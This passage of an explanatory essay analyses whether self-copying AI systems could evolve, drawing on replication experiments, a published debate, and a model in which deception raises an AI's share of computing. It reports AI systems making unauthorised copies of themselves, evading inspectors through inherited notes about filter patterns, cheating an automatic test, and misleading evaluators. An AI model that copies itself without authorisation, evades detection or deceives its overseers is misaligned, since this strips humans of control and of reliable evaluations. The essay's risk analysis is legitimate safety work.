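### Copies that differ from their parents

In the second method, a model learns to write out a short program that acts as its genome. The program trains a new model to write out the same program. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies. Every error in the rest was fatal, because almost any change breaks a computer program. Hintze then added text that the program copied but never ran. One model had a harmless error in this text and passed it to all 20 of its offspring. One of those offspring then passed it to all 20 of its own.

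To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze let 100 deliberately poor copiers compete for a limited amount of computing. Only about 5.5% of the original model's offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations the figure was 92%, mostly because of two mutations. The population nearly failed in generations one to three, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce.

In an earlier version of this experiment, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to reproduce. A mutant that hardly trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. As in the simulations where selection favoured plasticity despite its fitness penalty, a trait that helped an individual compete with its neighbours destroyed the population.

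In longer runs, the parts of the text under selection adapted and the others decayed. One lineage carried instructions for a simple block-catching game. Its program varied those instructions far more than the rest of the text, and the lineage played perfectly after 107 steps. Another lineage started with the answers to 100 questions, which did not affect selection, and could still answer 84 after 300 steps.

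Random changes to copied weights worked much less well. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Models that could still reproduce improved on the same game from 50% to between 57 and 60% on average, then stalled. At the highest rate most populations died out, because mutations affected the ability to play and the ability to reproduce together, and most mutations that had any effect damaged reproduction.

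Twelve populations at that rate survived because, in each, a mutation had disabled the instruction that altered the weights. Its carriers did well because their offspring were exact copies, so none was broken. When Hintze ran 80 more populations in which exact copies could not reproduce, all of them died out. Unlike organisms, these models could reduce their mutation rate to zero, and selection favoured this even though it ended their evolution.

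Teaching is the only method that Hintze tried with a real pretrained model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights. A new model trained on 2 billion tokens of Qwen's output learned to reproduce the program almost exactly, but on general benchmarks it kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Hintze expects every further generation to lose more. Making this copy took two days on a rented data-centre chip or three on a consumer graphics card. With 10 billion tokens each, 100 copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer card.

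The models that take little compute to teach also cannot write the program. Hintze asked nine leading models to write one, and five succeeded, as did two open-weight models with about 30 billion weights. The smallest of these was 45 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B. Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not on course to evolve in these ways, but leaves open whether a better design could keep the weight-changing populations from collapsing. The remaining method, fine-tuning a copy, would be closer to Lamarckian inheritance.

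### One set of weights, one way to fail

A large model that copied itself with current techniques would most likely copy its weight file. The copies would then share the same weights, so one countermeasure that they could not handle in context could stop them all.

Suppose each new countermeasure has a 20% chance of defeating every agent that runs a given set of weights. A population with identical weights, however large, has about an 11% chance of surviving ten countermeasures (0.8^10). If the population started with five different models whose weaknesses were independent, the chance that at least one survived all ten would be about 43%. Models trained on similar data probably share many weaknesses, which would lower that figure.

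Hintze's statement that exact copies cannot evolve applies only to weights, because copies with identical weights can still differ in their prompts, stored notes and scaffolds. The agents in the market experiment adapted through inherited prompts alone. Copying a page of notes also takes almost no compute, whereas changing the weights takes at least a fine-tuning run.

A population that relied on notes would probably stay within the range of responses its weights allow. Similarly, a scaffold helped the same model in some ARC-AGI-3 games but not in others.

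Notes can also go out of date, like the alga's leftover glycerol. If a copy records the pattern a filter looks for and the filter's operators then change that pattern, descendants that follow the note may do worse than those without it. Strong selection could also make the notes uniform, as it did with the prompts in most runs of the token market. The population would then face the next countermeasure with identical weights and nearly identical instructions.

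### What tests of replication have shown

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite two studies that directly tested whether AI systems can copy themselves. In their account, a 2025 study found that AI systems replicated without being explicitly prompted to, and a 2026 study found that language models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in computers.

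Hintze notes that research on AI self-replication has so far meant copying weights. These studies therefore test whether a model can copy itself. For a population to persist, each copy must also leave, on average, at least one working successor before someone removes it. If half of all attempts succeed and a copy usually lasts long enough for only one attempt, the population halves each generation.

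Evolution would also require inherited differences that affect which copies succeed. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the copying they cite is not a product of evolution, but they argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026, biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *PNAS* about *evolvable AI*, meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish two kinds of scenario. In a *breeder* scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They write that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception,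 even in very simple systems.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two reasons why AI breeding might not stay under control. First, any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever helps a system escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Second, thousands of years of breeding have made animals easier to control, but breeding AI for intelligence may make it harder to control.

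The first argument is right about the direction of selection, but a population can evolve towards escape and still die out. Suppose inspectors looking for unauthorised copies miss 1% of ordinary ones and 10% of those that carry a useful note. There are a million ordinary copies and 100 with the note, and each survivor makes 20 copies before the next inspection. The ordinary copies fall to a fifth of their number in each round, while those with the note double.

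| Round | Ordinary copies | Copies with the note |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 6 | 64 | 6,400 |

This is evolutionary rescue. If the inspectors missed only 4% of copies with the note, each round would leave 0.8 times as many of them, and both groups would disappear even though selection still favoured the note. Control can be imperfect, but it has to keep every inherited variant shrinking, including variants nobody has seen yet. The institute recommends a stricter standard, centralised human control of reproduction that is "absolute and complete".

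The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the danger is further off. In his first response, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he accepts that AI systems undergo a form of selection but argues that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* (Human Progress) applies the same criterion to animals. An animal is domesticated if humans decide which individuals breed, and feral if it has regained autonomy. House cats are only partly domesticated because many choose their own mates.

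Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that searching for better prompts or models is domesticated evolution, because humans define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. Boudry and Friederich's earlier paper, *The Selfish Machine?*, argued that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. It also conceded that AI systems that reproduced and competed without supervision could be a grave danger.

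Müller and colleagues answered a shorter version of Boudry's case in *PNAS* in July. They argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour and may never see a rare but catastrophic failure. They add that deception would give AI systems leverage over humans, which could help them become able to replicate with inherited variation. Because some experts think society could collapse, Müller and colleagues want regulators to plan for the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

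Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that for millennia breeders selected animals by their visible traits without understanding genes. He also argues that what looks like deception in a language model doesn't serve the model's own interests, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He points out that bans can do harm too, as when countries suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots although the disease caused far more of them. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

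The two sides agree on the danger of uncontrolled evolution and on at least one remedy, but disagree about how close the danger is. The replication studies settle only part of that disagreement. The agents in those studies could copy themselves, but nobody has described a population of AI systems that reproduces outside the lab with inherited differences.

Boudry suggests that drives such as self-preservation might evolve only after millions of rounds of selection. Smaller changes can take far fewer. Bacteria became resistant to ampicillin, and prompts adapted to a market, within 25 rounds. A population of copies might become harder to remove without evolving anything like a drive, by inheriting a few instructions that happened to work.

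### When humans decide which systems reproduce

Boudry's argument about deception assumes that deceiving people does not help an AI reproduce. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) examines what follows if it does. In Harris's model, each AI designs its own successors, humans decide how much computing its descendants receive, and this allocation is the AI's fitness. The model therefore describes a breeder scenario in which the breeders do not choose the variation.

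Biological models usually treat mutations as small and roughly reversible. Harris instead treats possible AI designs as an endlessly branching tree, in which a successor may have little in common with its parent and no lineage returns to an earlier design. Fitness does not necessarily rise, and can fall towards zero if each AI designs a worse successor.

Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the *lineage exponent*, the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness of an AI's descendants. Suppose one AI leaves four successors but all its descendants leave only one each, while another AI and all its descendants leave two each. In the fourth generation, the first line has four members and the second has 16. The lineage exponents are 1 and 2, so the AI with fewer immediate successors has more descendants in the long run.

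In Harris's model, fitness converges on the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, whose descendants are all identical to it. These locked lines preserve good designs while other lines keep exploring, much as the archive does in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In Hintze's experiment, by contrast, exact copying took over and evolution stopped.

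By the same reasoning, if an AI's fitness is its real ability plus whatever it gains by misleading its evaluators, selection favours deception as well as ability. Suppose an honest system has an ability of 8 and scores 8, while a deceptive one has an ability of 7 but appears 3 points better than it is, and so scores 10. If computing is allocated in proportion to score and successors resemble their parents, the deceptive system's line grows 1.25 times as fast and gains about a ninefold advantage in ten generations.

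Neither system needs an interest in its own survival for this to happen. Human control over reproduction therefore offers no protection when the humans are being misled. Harris suggests that limiting fitness and basing it on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment may help. Such tests are probably better than impressions, but an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine cheated an automatic test too. Harris also finds that even maximum fitness can come with catastrophic outcomes if there is no limit to the harm an AI can do.

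These conclusions come from a simplified model in which AIs do not communicate with each other or change how they design successors in response to other AIs or to human behaviour. The model therefore leaves out an AI that studies its evaluators, a possibility that worries Müller and colleagues.

### The gradual-change formula as an analogy

The formula for the critical rate of environmental change, which gave a wide margin for the great tits at Wytham, might seem to offer a way to predict whether unauthorised copies could keep up with countermeasures. Its terms have rough counterparts in the case of the copies.

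| Symbol | Counterpart in a population of copies | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | Time from one copy to the next | Probably far shorter than a bird's generation |
| r_max | Growth rate of copies that no countermeasure affects | Unknown; available computing would limit it |
| *h*²σ² | Inherited variation in behaviour | Zero from weights if copying is exact; unknown from notes and scaffolds |
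| *B* | How far the best behaviour moves as countermeasures change | Unknown, with no unit like the degree |
| *b* | How far behaviour adjusts in context | Unknown |
| γ | How steeply success falls away from the best behaviour | Unknown |

A shorter generation time would raise the critical rate. If *T* fell to a hundredth of its value and nothing else changed, the critical rate would be 10 times higher. If r_max also rose in inverse proportion to *T*, as it roughly does across bird species, the critical rate would be 100 times higher.

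Learning that copies write back for their descendants would raise it further. Suppose that, in addition to selection, inherited learning closes a fraction λ of the lag in each generation, as in Lo and Zhao's model. The critical rate becomes

η_c = [(γ × *h*²σ² + λ) / (|*B* − *b*| × *T*)] × √(2 r_max *T* / γ)

With λ at zero, this is the original formula. For the great tits, γ × *h*²σ² is about 0.016. A λ of 0.2 would raise the sum to 0.216 and the critical rate about 13-fold. Lo and Zhao cite a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, which predicted that artificial organisms would evolve much faster than natural ones because they could pass on acquired characteristics directly.

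If all copies have identical weights, prompts and scaffolds, and none of them writes anything back, both *h*²σ² and λ are zero. The critical rate is then also zero, unless plasticity exactly matches the moving optimum.

These calculations give only the direction of each effect. Vedder and colleagues needed decades of records to estimate *b* for a single population of birds. Nobody has measured *B*, *b*, γ or the inherited variance for a population of self-copying agents, and no such population is available to measure. A score on ARC-AGI-3 cannot replace *b*, because it does not measure how much behaviour changes in response to a given change in countermeasures.

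Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful, but think regulators will find it hard to apply without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both a model and the whole agentic system around it.

### An opponent that responds

The formula assumes that the optimum moves at a steady pace regardless of what the population does, so better measurements would not make it a good guide here. When great tits learn to lay earlier, caterpillars do not respond by coming out earlier. But people trying to remove unauthorised copies would watch how the copies behaved and direct the next countermeasure at whatever tactics were working.

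Suppose copies can avoid detection by four equally good methods, and each new filter blocks the most common one. The next filter removes every copy if they all use the same method, but only a quarter of them if they are divided equally among the four. A population that relies on one method may look perfectly adapted until the filter changes. Plasticity could increase this risk if identical weights led every copy to the same solution.

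The opponents can also choose the timing. In the jumping-optimum example, a sudden shift of 10 units almost wiped out the population that lacked plasticity. If the optimum had moved one unit every ten generations, the lag would never have exceeded about 3 units, and the population would have kept growing. Opponents who held back ten countermeasures and released them together could therefore destroy a population that would have adapted to them one at a time, so the average pace of countermeasures would be a poor guide to whether the population survives.

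Waiting is risky because the population can grow in the meantime, and a larger population is more likely to include a variant that survives. The countermeasures may also be hard to keep secret. But surprise countermeasures give the copies no reliable cue, which makes it harder for them to adapt in context, and their notes from earlier encounters may mislead them.
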